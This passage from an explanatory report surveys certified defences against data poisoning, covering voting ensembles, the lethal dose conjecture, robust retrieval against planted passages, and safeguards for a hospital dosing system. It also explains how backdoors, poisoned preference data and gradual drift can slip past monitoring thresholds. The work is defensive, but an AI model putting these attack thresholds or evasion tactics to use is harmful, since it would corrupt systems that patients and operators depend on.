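|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
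| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Using more models strengthens the guarantee only while each model can still learn the task. A model can learn to recognise digits from 20 examples, but not the everyday objects in CIFAR-10.

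The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the images but only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was right 89% of the time and tolerated 392 false labels. A hospital that owns its X-rays but pays outsiders to label them could use this version.

#### When every model gets some poison

Voting fails if the attacker can poison the training data of most of the models. In the invented hospital, the 100 forged records would spread over all 50 groups, about two in each, alongside the records of eight genuine patients from the subgroup. Every model would then recommend about 11 mg, so the vote would unanimously favour the wrong dose.

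The hospital can avoid this by grouping records by clinic instead of by content. A dishonest clinic can then spoil only one model, however many records it forges, so nine dishonest clinics cannot overturn a vote of 35 to 15. This works only if clinics sign their records, because otherwise one attacker could pose as many clinics.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. Voting may protect against more poison than the certificate guarantees. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), 20 small language models voted on each token after an attack had altered 10% of their preference data, which is more than any certificate for 20 models covers. The attack succeeded in 9–47% of cases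 against a single model, depending on the subject and the randomness of the output, but in at most 3% against the vote.

One possible reason is that each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, splitting the data can leave every model with too few. Dividing the example corpus among just three models would leave each with about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The certificate for three models covers only one poisoned document. The attacker could respond by planting 750 documents, or about 500 if they could direct them to two of the three groups. A secret grouping rule would prevent the attacker from choosing the groups. This reasoning extrapolates from experiments with single models, so the protection is promising but not guaranteed.

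### How much poison any method could withstand

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient way of learning needs n clean records to get a particular case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. The intuition is that with N/n poisoned records, a random sample of n contains one on average, so even the smallest sample sufficient for learning is no longer reliably clean.

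In a data set of 10,000 patients, a rule that takes 100 records to learn could still be learned despite about 100 poisoned ones. If a rule concerns only one patient in 250 and takes ten examples to learn, a random sample needs 2,500 records to include that many, so the limit falls to about four poisoned records. These limits are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the conjecture leaves a constant factor open, but they show why rare cases are hard to protect by any method.

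Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only for simplified problems, such as memorising unrelated facts and separating groups that follow bell curves. They assume an attacker who knows how clean data is distributed and can remove records as well as add them, which few real attackers can do. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture may overstate the danger of attacks on overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned records may be unable to damage every case at once.

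If the conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models learn efficiently. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the models on varied copies of each image, so that they learned more from the same data. This doubled the number of changes the vote tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the number of changes the vote is guaranteed to tolerate by training several models on each record.

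Other researchers certify a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates bounds on how much a few arbitrarily altered records could affect training, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) seeks exact answers for unmodified training. Exact answers can be hard to compute even for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the smallest number of false labels needed to change one decision is NP-complete for these models, which means that no known method solves every large case in a feasible time. They therefore calculate upper and lower limits on that number.

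Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random samples of the data with random noise and average the resulting predictions. Their certificate can cover altered records, false labels and a trigger in the new case at the same time. They assume that the attacker changes existing records but cannot add or delete any, which fits a dishonest annotator better than someone who plants web pages.

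### Answering from each document separately

Voting takes less computation when applied to retrieval, because it requires no extra training. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence in which a language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately. Software then counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and gives the rest to the model to write a final answer. A planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however persuasive it is.

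The researchers tested this with 100 current-affairs questions, ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage. An ordinary system built on the small model Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the questions, and the system that counted keywords gave it to 15%. Without an attack, the keyword-counting system was right 71% of the time, about as often as the ordinary system. It was guaranteed to answer 38% of the questions correctly whatever passage an attacker planted. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, depending on the task and the version of the method.

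The guarantee no longer holds when five of ten passages are false. In the invented document store, five planted texts about warfarin outranked the only four genuine ones, so counting would confirm the false dose. Even a single planted text is harder to defend against when few passages answer the question. In these tests, a keyword had to occur in at least a fifth of the answers or in three, whichever was fewer. A planted dose would therefore have to appear in two of ten answers, but one occurrence is enough if only five passages contain an answer. The method also works less well when an answer combines several documents, such as one with the standard dose and another with the adjustment for kidney disease.

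Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that counting keywords discards too much information. They also obtain an answer from each document, but then use another model to find contradictions between the answers, and keep the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, they choose the one with higher-ranked documents. Their proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false and that the contradiction detector rarely errs. The detector they used was about 91% accurate on ordinary examples and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Preferring high ranks makes sense for a search engine whose operators have fought manipulation for decades. It makes less sense for a hospital's own retriever, which ranks planted texts highly if they resemble the question.

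More recent methods depend on similar conditions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) requires an honest majority and a text-analysis model that the attacker cannot query. The standard test in *PRA-RAG* (2026) has one planted text among eight. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) explains that a panel of models cannot replace separating the documents, because planted texts can mislead every model that reads the same collection.

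### Decisions that allow for poisoned data

Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. They should know how much confidence each source deserves and what to do when that confidence fails. He also recommends exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI output.

One such defence is to test every new version of the system on a protected set of reference cases. Specialists decide the right dose for each case without the system's help, and the hospital stores the cases where data suppliers cannot read or alter them. A supplier who knew the cases could poison the data in a way that did not affect the system's answers to them. The set should include many rare and dangerous cases, which a random sample would mostly miss.

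Staged use adds evidence from real patients. At first, doctors prescribe as before while the system only records what it would have advised. A trial with 400 patients would be enough to reveal the error of 1 mg in the subgroup with kidney disease, if the hospital knows to check that subgroup. A backdoor would stay inactive throughout the trial, so the hospital also needs limits that still apply afterwards. For example, whenever the advice differs from a standard dosing table by more than 20%, a pharmacist could calculate the dose before seeing the system's recommendation. This would stop a backdoor that doubles the dose, but not one that raises it by 10%.

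The hospital should decide in advance when to stop using the system. If p is the probability that the system is poisoned, H the expected harm of using a poisoned system for a day and C the expected harm of a day without it, stopping is better when p × H is greater than C. If H is 50 times C, the hospital should stop once p exceeds 2%, long before it has proof. In practice these figures are rough guesses, and an attacker might raise a false suspicion to make the hospital switch off a sound system. A fallback that works well lowers C and makes such a trick less damaging. The fallback may be a dosing table that staff still practise using, or an earlier version of the model if the ledger shows that it was never trained on data from the suspect source.

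### Which defence suits which data

| Setting | Provenance | Voting | Decision procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small clinical data sets | Well suited, because sources are few and known | Useful if each clinic gets one vote, but weak for rare patients | Well suited, because specialists can supply reference cases |
| Open web corpora | Protects listed files and snapshots, but not most crawled pages | Large certificates require very small models | The main protection for buyers, who control neither data nor training |
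| Document stores | Well suited to a hospital's own guidelines | Useful if several genuine documents answer the question | Doctors can open the sources |
| Live feeds | Identifies the device, but a compromised device can sign false readings | Useful if independent devices measure the same thing | Needs a fallback that staff can start quickly |

Live feeds leave little time for checking, but a system can use a reading immediately and delay learning from it. A hospital could hold new readings out of training for a month, while laboratory results confirm or contradict them. As with protected meters in a power grid, a few devices that the attacker cannot reach are more useful than many exposed ones.

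The NSA guidance treats slow changes in a system's performance as probably natural drift and abrupt ones as probably an attack. An attacker can exploit this rule by changing the data gradually. If the system retrains every week and staff investigate any weekly jump in the dose of more than 0.5 mg, false readings that add 0.1 mg a week will raise the dose by 1 mg in ten weeks without an alarm. Comparing each version with a fixed early one, as well as with last week's, would reveal the accumulated change, but not whether an attacker or a change in the patients had caused it.
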